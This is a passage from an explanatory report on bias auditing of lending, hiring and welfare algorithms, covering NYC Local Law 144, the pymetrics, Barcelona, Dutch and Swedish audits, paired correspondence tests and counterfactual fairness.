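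Lenders also test the riskiest models for disparate impact, using measures such as the impact ratio or the difference between groups' average scores. They seldom know borrowers' race outside mortgage lending, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses. One lender compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate, and treats the model as low-risk if it doesn't widen the differences between groups. That lender assumes its records accurately reflect borrowers' risk of default, which is known as the "what you see is what you get" assumption.

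If the lender finds a disparity, it looks for a less discriminatory alternative. Most lenders described "drop-one" analysis, which means removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. This takes few resources and is easy to explain, but a complex model can often reconstruct the missing variable from the others. One engineer said the method no longer works. A few lenders instead build thousands of versions of the model and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1 or 2% of the original.

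How much the search for a fairer model can achieve depends on how much accuracy a lender will give up, and regulators have not said how much that should be. Some lenders won't give up any. One specialist described modellers who score a model on how well it separates borrowers who default from those who repay, with 1 as a perfect score. If the original scored 0.50, they would reject a fairer version that scored 0.49. Yet the same lenders might let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5% before retraining it, which makes it doubtful that so small a loss matters to the business.

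The fair-lending team usually cannot require the lender to use a fairer model. An engineer explained that the team gives legal advice, and an executive may decide that the fairer model is not worth its cost. The lender then writes a memo for the regulator that describes the tests and explains why it rejected any alternatives. Some interviewees thought the paperwork had become the main purpose of the process. At another lender, staff often skipped statistical tests for models that used ordinary credit data because they were confident they could justify those models.

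Fear of breaking one rule also makes it harder to follow another. To avoid appearing to use race in decisions, many lenders keep demographic data away from the people who build models. One engineer described developers who learned that their model had failed but were not allowed to see the analysis, so they had to guess what to change. Another lender lets developers run an automatic bias estimate but limits how often, in case they use repeated runs to infer borrowers' race.

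Despite these serious faults, the programmes exist, and the people who run them say examinations are the reason. A specialist who advises lenders said of fair-lending work, "They do it because they're afraid of regulation." A lawyer said the bank searched for alternatives more to avoid an unpleasant examination than to avoid being sued. This weakens Goodwin's prediction about Colorado, where liability without routine inspection is supposed to make companies test. Another lawyer warned that a company that tests voluntarily may increase its legal risk, because the results could be used against it.

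Examiners also influence what lenders leave out of their testing. The law covers many characteristics, but one engineer said testing was mostly for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Companies that sell credit scores but don't lend money are outside this examination system.

Black and colleagues relied on what people chose to tell them. They interviewed nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and some participants may have made their employers sound more careful than they are. The study also did not measure whether borrowers received fairer decisions. Examinations are confidential, so outsiders can rarely check.

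The system also depends on what each government tells its examiners to do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue lending bias cases on statistical evidence alone, and it has since finalised its proposal to remove disparate-impact liability from its credit regulation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act has not changed, and courts have consistently read it as covering disparate impact, so a bank that stopped testing could still lose a lawsuit. However, the people running these testing programmes worried less about lawsuits than about examiners.

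## What happened when New York City made bias audits compulsory?

New York City tried to make employers test their hiring tools by requiring them to publish the results, whereas American banks test their models mainly because government examiners visit them. The city's Local Law 144 names the groups to compare and the metric to compute, so it comes closer than most laws to prescribing a standard fairness audit. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, and researchers and state auditors have since examined the law's effects.

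### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website before using the tool. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice of the tool's use and of the characteristics it will assess. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one.

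The auditor must not have been involved in developing, selling or using the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in a company that was. The employer or the tool's seller still hires the auditor, so this is a commissioned audit.

If the tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The auditor compares women with men, then seven racial and ethnic groups, then the fourteen combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, such as Asian women. The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must also state how many people of unknown sex or race the tool assessed.

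Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces it, tells employers that the law does not require them to take any particular action on the results, although other laws still forbid discrimination. Under the ISO definition, an audit compares evidence with a requirement, but a Local Law 144 audit only produces the evidence.

An employer that breaks the law can face a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

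### The scoring rate

Many tools give each candidate a score and let the employer choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, which half the candidates exceed. A group's scoring rate is the share of its members who score above that median, and its impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group.

The department's rules illustrate this with a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". These are some of the results.

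| | Applicants | Scoring rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 92 | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Women | 76 | 44.7% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 28 | 64.2% | 1.00 |
| Black | 32 | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| Asian | 24 | 41.7% | 0.65 |
| White | 40 | 37.5% | 0.58 |

Three of these ratios are below four-fifths, and the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. Under Local Law 144, an employer could publish the figures and keep using the tool.

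The impact ratio at the median can differ greatly from the ratio at the cut-off an employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio at the median is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and they are 15 men and five women, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the ratio is 0.33. A gap at the median can also disappear among the top scorers.

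The department first proposed comparing groups' average scores, but changed the formula after public comments. The change had some merit, because a seller could raise the ratio of averages without changing anyone's rank. If men average 50 points and women 40, the ratio is 0.80, but adding 50 points to everyone's score raises it to 0.90. The share of each group above the median would stay the same. A better rule would have required comparing the rates at which groups pass the cut-offs employers actually use.

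### Null compliance

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the audits as a job seeker would (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers were drawn from those that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

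Nobody outside the companies can tell whether most employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight in a decision and splits the rest equally between an interview and references, the law applies. If a second employer uses the same software but gives the interview 40% and the score 35%, the law probably doesn't apply, and applicants can't tell which of the two employers is covered.

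Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that the absence of a published audit doesn't show whether an employer has broken the law. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have kept its audit private. Of the 26 employers that replied to the team's letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. It is unclear whether its New York applicants are better off, because no law requires employers to publish figures on the bias of their human recruiters.

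Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but employers have a reason to publish only favourable results. Fines for withholding an audit are at most $547,500 a year, while a low published ratio could help applicants win a much more expensive lawsuit. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began searching. This does not prove that the published audits are more favourable than the unpublished ones, but given these incentives, I expect they are.

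### How missing data can turn a pass into a failure

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, covered every audit its team could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. The team collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of position. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count of nine in 386, because a full audit can contain 23 ratios and needs only one low ratio to be included in the 53%. Some low ratios also come from tiny groups, in which one more selection can lift the ratio above 0.8.

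The more serious problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several audits these people far outnumbered those whose race and sex were known. The law lets auditors leave them out of the calculations as long as they report how many they left out.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits for each group's selection rate. If x people are missing and all of them belong to one group, that group's true rate must lie between two values:

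selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

A group's selection rate is lowest if the tool rejected all the missing people and highest if it selected all of them. Dividing each of these limits by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

The department's example for selection tools has enough detail to try this. The tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84, above the four-fifths threshold. According to a note, the tool also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. The table below keeps the white selection rate fixed and varies the assumptions about those 250 people.

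| Assumption about the 250 people | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the rules allow | 0.84 |
| All are Black, and the tool rejected them all | 0.51 |
| All are Black, and the tool selected them all | 1.27 |
| 38 are Black (the same share as among known applicants), all rejected | 0.77 |
| 38 are Black, all selected | 0.94 |

The 250 were almost certainly not all Black, but just 22 rejected Black applicants among them would push the ratio below 0.8.

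In the published audits that gave the number of people whose demographic group was unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the most extreme assumption about those people. The figure fell to 28% when Gerchick and colleagues assumed that they had the same mix of groups as everyone else. Both figures are worst cases and include ratios that were already below 0.8, so they show how little the audits rule out and are not estimates of how many tools discriminate.

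Auditors could easily narrow the range by reporting how many people of unknown group the tool selected, though the law does not require this. If the tool in the example had selected 125 of the 250 people of unknown group, at most 125 rejected Black applicants could be missing from the count, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.64.

### Pooled data, test data and plain errors

Auditors normally have to use "historical data", meaning records of the tool in use, but these can come from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from HireVue, an interview software company, and thought the reports probably shared the same analyses. Readers of such a report usually can't tell how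 many of the applicants, if any, had applied to the employer that posted it. Employers also set different cut-offs, and pooling results across jobs can hide a disparity in one of them.

If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data" instead. The rules require an explanation of where the test data came from but set no standard for its quality. About 16% of the reports used it. In one case the auditor created applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores tend to give every group a similar scoring rate regardless of how the real tool scores people, because the tool did not produce them. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

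Auditors calculated impact ratios differently because they disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The group with the highest selection rate has a ratio of 1 by definition, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did. The department's own example is also inconsistent. One table shows the tool selecting 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, and another shows it selecting 172 of 395, which would lower their impact ratio from 0.97 to 0.84.

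Companies still drew strong conclusions. The law set no pass mark, so auditors and sellers could set their own. One dashboard marked every result green although the audit relied entirely on test data. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

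### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

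The figure of 17 counts potential violations rather than companies, so it does not show that half the companies broke the law. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. The department had found the 32 companies through lists of employers with published audits, which Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made, so these employers had all made some visible effort to comply. The comparison is strong evidence that the department reviewed audits badly, but it does not cover employers that published none.

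The department mostly waited for complaints and received only two over the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer.

Two complaints in two years would be weak evidence of compliance even if the hotline had worked. Applicants rarely have grounds to complain because they do not see the tool or how much weight an employer gives it.

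### Why the law produced so little

Better enforcement would solve only some of these problems. An inspector can find an audit that is out of date or that the employer never posted. But as long as employers decide how much weight to give a score, they can also decide whether the law covers them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before they use a tool, and that the agency publish all the audits in one place. To end null compliance, the city would also have to require employers that use no covered tool to say so and explain why. Inspectors could then check those statements against company records.

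The metric has limits that better enforcement cannot fix. It covers race and sex but not age or disability, so even perfect Local Law 144 audits would not address the age claims against Workday. Like demographic parity, it also does not account for whether candidates were qualified.

Disclosure was also supposed to let job seekers avoid employers with biased tools. The students who looked for audits clicked through 17 to 19 pages on average and often found nothing. An applicant who did find an audit would learn how a tool had treated groups of people, possibly at other companies, and would then have to decide whether to give up a job over it, which few people can afford to do.

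### The case for the law

A serious defence of the law is that it created a public record where there had been almost none. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a research institute's comment on the draft rules, describes the law as one of the first in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms. Nearly all the criticism above depends on this public record. Outsiders could calculate the effect of missing data only because the final rules required auditors to state how many people were missing, which the department added after public comments.

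Other systems reveal less to the public than New York's. Bank examiners can see a lender's tests, but the public cannot, and the draft European standard would record a provider's choices in documents that applicants never read. In New York the public could read the audit results, but for two years hardly anyone with legal power checked them.

The decision to leave out a pass mark can also be defended. A legal threshold of 0.8 would have given employers a reason to adjust results by race or sex, which federal law restricts, and to choose whichever data set met the threshold. Publishing only the ratio is more honest than issuing a certificate, provided that readers understand the ratio as a measurement.

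### The city's response

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the city's technology office and ask companies to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a way to find violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting Group, carries out Local Law 144 audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

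Soon afterwards, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner at about the start of 2026. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since given the department more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing city laws.

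In May 2026 City Council Member Julie Won proposed an AI oversight office within the department, with an online portal for complaints. The office could recommend penalties but not impose them. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect the city's own employees.

These steps could make ignoring the law much riskier for employers. But they would not change the median cut-off, the treatment of missing data or the definition of a covered tool, so an employer that ranks a tool's score second among its criteria could still avoid an audit.

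## What have audits of working systems found?

New York's published audits contain only summary figures, so readers cannot regroup the data to see whether the verdict changes. A few researchers and journalists have obtained much more detailed records of real decisions. Their audits of hiring and benefit systems suggest that how the auditor groups decisions, and which steps the auditor treats as part of the system, can affect the verdict as much as the choice of metric.

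### Four million job applications

The company pymetrics sold hiring software to large employers. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5.

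Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, made between December 2018 and December 2022. They counted an impact ratio as adverse impact if it was below 0.8 and statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had already published a similar result.

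Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because the American guidelines apply to one job at a time. Enough applicants had reported their race to test 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, and 82 of these (10.6%) showed it. Those 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. If the software had recommended Black applicants for those jobs at the same rate as the most recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of the tested positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants.

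A small invented example shows how pooling can hide such gaps.

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 140 of 200 (70%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Analyst job | 150 of 300 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Both jobs | 290 of 500 (58%) | 270 of 500 (54%) | 0.93 |

The warehouse job dilutes the gap in the analyst job when the two are pooled. The warehouse job was also easier to get, and more Black than white applicants applied for it, which raises the overall selection rate for Black applicants. Dilution alone would be enough to pass the four-fifths rule, since the pooled ratio would be 0.83 if 250 people of each race had applied for each job. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues give the extreme case of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, yet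 recommends the same share of each sex overall.

Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any single job, as in the earlier example of technical and office jobs. Both kinds of mistake are possible in New York's pooled audits.

The gaps are surprising because pymetrics tried to remove disparities from each model before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process limited adverse impact. The gaps may have arisen because a model balanced on one set of people can still be unbalanced on the people who later apply for a particular job.

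The 10.6% figure is a share of the positions that Bommasani and colleagues could test, which were fewer than half of the total, and about 60% of applicants did not report their race. The 25.9% figure is higher, probably in part because a gap reaches statistical significance more easily in a job with many applicants. Many applicants also lived outside the United States, where the four-fifths rule has no legal force. Nobody knew which applicants would have done the job well, so Bommasani and colleagues could not test for equal opportunity or judge whether employers could justify the scores.

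### The same people, rejected repeatedly

The pymetrics records also show a possible harm that group metrics cannot detect. Suppose two employers each reject half of the women and half of the men who apply, so that both have an impact ratio of 1. About a quarter of the people who apply to both will be rejected by both if the employers' decisions are unrelated, but half will be if the employers use the same model. An auditor with only one employer's records would see the same figures in either case.

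Some employers shared a pymetrics model. More often, they had different models that relied on the same evidence, because pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If rejections had been independent and each position had rejected the average 42% of its applicants, about 3% would have got none. Bommasani and colleagues used a more exact baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate, and found more repeated rejection than it predicted, however many positions people applied for. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation for any of them, though that was only about 20 people.

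This does not prove that the shared vendor was at fault, since weak applicants would fail repeatedly even if every employer judged them independently. Bommasani and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence against that explanation. First, they had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. Nobody in the sample was unsuitable for every job, although some may have been unsuitable for the jobs they wanted.

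Second, they reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers had designed the invented applicants to be about equally appealing, which left few weak candidates for employers to agree about.

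Even if the excess partly reflects real differences between applicants, counting repeated rejections is useful in an audit because it tracks one person across many employers, while an impact ratio covers a group at one employer or in one pool. Discrimination law may not help people whom a vendor's models keep rejecting if they share no protected characteristic. Employers can't count these people from their own records, so an auditor would need the vendor's data.

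### Seven stages in Barcelona

Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, uses a commercial platform called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who chooses search terms and runs a search. TalentClue returns a set of profiles, the analyst draws up a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined these seven stages using about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022. Each entry pairs one candidate with one vacancy.

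Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting was less equal.

| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
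| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.78 |

The agency also matched women to vacancies whose minimum salary was, on average, €1,147 lower than for those matched to men. Differences in the occupations women and men seek do not fully explain this gap, because it appeared within 15 of the 20 sectors.

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall outcomes would have cleared the system. That is true of an audit of hires, but an audit of shortlisting would have found a gap between the sexes without looking at salaries. Overall shortlisting rates differed by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 points in 2022. Pooling is therefore only part of the reason the reassuring figure differs from the worrying ones, since they also describe different stages of hiring. The finding of equal hiring also rests on incomplete records, because the agency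 doesn't systematically collect employers' final decisions.

The choice of year could also have changed the verdict. Shortlisting rates fell from about 18% to about 9% over the period. If there were roughly as many women as men, the impact ratio rose from about 0.7 to nearly 0.9, which would take the system from failing the four-fifths rule to passing it. Nobody has established why these figures changed. Galdón-Clavell, who works at the auditing company Eticas.ai, concludes that agencies should monitor such systems continuously. That makes sense, though it would also bring work to companies like Eticas.ai.

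An audit can't calculate a selection rate for a group that is missing from the data. People aged 55 and over are 15.6% of Barcelona's workforce, but the records contain effectively none of them. They may not have registered, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Galdón-Clavell noticed their absence only by comparing the records with official labour statistics.

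The auditors also could not trace the gaps to a cause. Neither they nor the agency could inspect how TalentClue matches and ranks candidates. The platform lets analysts filter people by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did so or which search terms they used. The data did not include candidates' skills or experience, and 24% of entries did not give a gender. Women may have had less of the experience employers wanted, or the platform or the analysts may have passed over equally qualified women. Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies demand access to this kind of information before buying a system.

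### Dutch student grants

From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch student finance agency, DUO, checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents actually lived away from them. A simple formula gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents. Staff then chose whom to investigate from the list, usually with a home visit.

The formula did not use ethnicity, and DUO held no data on it. The national statistics office supplied group-level figures on the origins of more than 300,000 students for Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), an outside study that DUO requested. The table compares students of Dutch origin with students of non-European background, who were born outside Europe or have a parent who was.

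| How much more likely students of non-European background were to be in each group | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk by the formula | 2.0 times | 0.9 times |
| Selected by staff for a check | 6.2 times | 3.6 times |

An audit of the formula alone would have found a large disparity in 2014 and almost none in 2019. But the 2019 result depends on which students are counted, because the formula could not rate students whose parents' address was unknown, many of whom were born outside Europe. Among the students it did rate, the published figures imply that it labelled 48% of those with a non-European background as high risk, compared with 34% of everyone else, a ratio of 1.4.

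Most of the disparity arose when staff selected students, after the formula had rated their risk. In 2014, among students rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select one of non-European background as one of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. Their instructions, such as not to visit student houses, may have contributed, but Algorithm Audit did not investigate how the disparity arose.

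In the same year, students of non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a home visit that found no misuse. This ratio compares false positive shares, the measure Amsterdam chose for Smart Check. Comparing precision gives the opposite result, because the published figures imply that DUO found misuse in about 60% of its visits to students of non-European background and about 17% of its visits to everyone else.

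Those percentages are weak evidence of how often each group misused the grant, because staff did not choose students at random, DUO itself decided what counted as misuse, and its random sample was too small to be conclusive. DUO could still have cited them in its defence, since checking one group more heavily does not by itself make each visit more likely to find misuse. In 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

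Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without data on ethnicity. They used software to sort the 2014 students into clusters by education, age and distance from their parents, looking for clusters whose students the formula often rated high risk. The formula rated 50% of students high risk in one cluster, against 3% and 19% in the other two. An estimated 41% of the students in that cluster had a non-European background, far more than in the others.

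The formula used only those three factors, so sorting students by them predictably produced clusters with different ratings. The auditors still needed the ethnicity figures to find out whom the formula had affected. Holstege and colleagues present the method as a starting point for human experts, which seems the right use for it. An auditor might also object to the effect on vocational students of any background. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) counts them among the students the system put at greater risk of investigation.

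### Swedish parental benefits

In Sweden, auditors had the random sample that the Dutch study lacked. The country's Social Insurance Agency used a machine learning model to select parents for investigation when they claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes how journalists got data from a supervisory body after the agency had refused their requests for information about its models for three years. The data covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017. The model had chosen 5,082 of them, and the other 1,047 were chosen at random. The random sample showed how often different groups made mistakes in their claims.

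Women made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, but the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select them. Among people who had made no mistake, it was 1.7 times as likely to flag a woman as a man. Its precision was also slightly lower for women, so women fared worse on all these measures. For people with a foreign background, the measures conflict, as they did in the COMPAS dispute. Among people who had made no mistake, the model was 2.4 times as likely to flag those with a foreign background as those with a Swedish background, but its precision was 1.2 times as high for the foreign-background group.

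The agency had designed its own fairness test, but it is unclear whether the agency ever used it. The first step compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. A group fails if its share doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points. If women were 60% of the random sample and men were 40%, the model could select almost four women for every man and still pass this step.

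If a group fails the first step, a second step compares its share of the people selected with its share of the selected people who had made mistakes. The group fails this step if the shares differ by more than ten percentage points. Suppose the model selects 600 women and 400 men, and 250 of each had made mistakes. Women are 60% of the people selected and 50% of those with mistakes. The difference is exactly ten points, so the model passes, even though its precision is 42% for women and 63% for men.

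Lighthouse Reports applied the agency's test to the data. Only people with higher education failed the first step, because the model selected so few of them. Every group passed the second step, so the model was acceptable under the agency's rules.

The agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that being selected for investigation did not disadvantage people, because a human investigator always made the final decision. That is a poor defence, because an investigation can delay money that a family needs. DUO's staff also made the final decisions, and the disparity grew at that stage.

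The Swedish data cover only one year, do not let auditors combine characteristics (so nobody could check how the model treated women with a foreign background), and do not distinguish honest mistakes from fraud. According to Computer Weekly, the agency has since suspended the model, after the data protection authority began to intervene in June 2025.

### Choosing the unit and the boundary

In cases like these, it is safer for an auditor to choose the unit of analysis before seeing the results and to give a reason for the choice. Dividing the data as finely as possible produces small groups, which give unreliable results, and anyone who tries enough divisions will find a low ratio somewhere by chance. An auditor who wants to clear a system can also pool the data until a gap disappears. For hiring, a single job is a sensible default because each job has its own applicants and requirements.

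The audit's boundary is harder to choose. A student cares whether an inspector comes to the door, not which stage of the process was responsible, so an audit should follow the decision that far. But no one can tell from an overall figure what to fix. Algorithm Audit's approach in the Netherlands avoids this problem by measuring the disparity after each stage as well as at the end. Rewriting the formula alone would have left most of the 2014 disparity in place. Barcelona's agency lacks the information to do a similar analysis.

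## How do auditors test whether a person's group changes the decision?

Barcelona's auditors could not tell whether women were shortlisted less often for better-paid jobs because of their sex or their experience. A paired test can separate these explanations. The auditor submits applications that are identical except for a signal of group membership, usually a name, and compares the decisions. If one group does better over many pairs, the signal must be the cause, because nothing else differs.

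### From housing to job applications

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) traces the method to American civic groups of the 1940s and 1950s, which worked with researchers to document racial discrimination. In the 1970s the federal housing department sponsored large tests in which people went through a home search, and the results influenced federal policy. But even carefully matched people differ in ways that are hard to measure, so many researchers switched to correspondence studies, which use invented written applications. In the best-known one, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements. Applications with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

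In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) used the method on a large enough scale to compare companies. They sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, in the experiment that Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed. They chose up to 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county. Most jobs received eight applications in four pairs, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. Software assigned education, work history and other details at random, so the two sets of applicants were alike on average.

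Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. That is an impact ratio of 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the names were the only systematic difference between the two groups, so the gap is evidence of direct discrimination. Kline and colleagues are unsure whether such statistics would be enough to win a lawsuit, but the statistics could help a regulator decide which companies to investigate.

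The gap varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a procedure that should wrongly include only about one. Some of the other 85 may also discriminate, because about 1,000 applications per company are too few to reliably detect a gap of two percentage points. Overall, employers contacted men and women equally often, but only because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

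### What a paired test misses

A paired test covers only the stage at which an auditor can submit an application. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 hiring studies, of which only 13 followed applicants to a job offer. The review found substantial further discrimination after the interview invitation. Paired tests also can't examine hiring through friends and contacts.

A paired test also cannot detect indirect discrimination. If an employer demands a qualification that few older women have, both applicants in a pair will have it or both will lack it, so the employer will treat them alike. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in the decisions of pymetrics' software, but a paired test would have missed it because the software did not use names.

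A name can also signal class as well as race. Family income and education vary among names within the same racial group, so Kline and colleagues checked whether employers responded differently to those names. They found no statistically significant differences. But with about 1,100 applications for each first name, the check could have missed a difference of one or two percentage points. It also could not detect an assumption about class that employers applied to all the Black names. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked the names they used and found that impressions of class closely followed race. A measured gap therefore reflects everything a name suggests, including class.

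### Counterfactual fairness

Changing a name changes what an employer sees, but race also affects people's lives before they apply. Counterfactual fairness, which requires that the person would have got the same decision as a member of another group, takes those earlier effects into account. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it with a causal model, which is a set of equations for how each fact about a person depends on others. A prediction Ŷ is fair to a person with characteristics x in group a if, for every value y and every other group a′,

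P(Ŷ_a(U) = y given x, a) = P(Ŷ_a′(U) = y given x, a)

The subscript is the group the model assigns to the person. U stands for background factors that group membership does not affect, so they are the same on both sides.

In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, an insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but cannot observe aggression. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. With invented numbers, suppose a car's redness equals its driver's aggression, plus 1 if the driver belongs to that race, and the insurer charges $100 per point of redness. A driver of that race whose car has a redness of 4 pays $400. To apply the criterion, an auditor first calculates the driver's aggression, which is 3. The auditor then changes the driver's race in the model but keeps the aggression the same, so the redness falls to 3 and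 the price to $300. The pricing is unfair under the criterion because the driver's race changes the price.

This insurer never looked at race, so a paired test that changed only the race on the application form would have found no difference. The insurer could satisfy counterfactual fairness by recording race and subtracting the extra point, but that may itself be direct discrimination.

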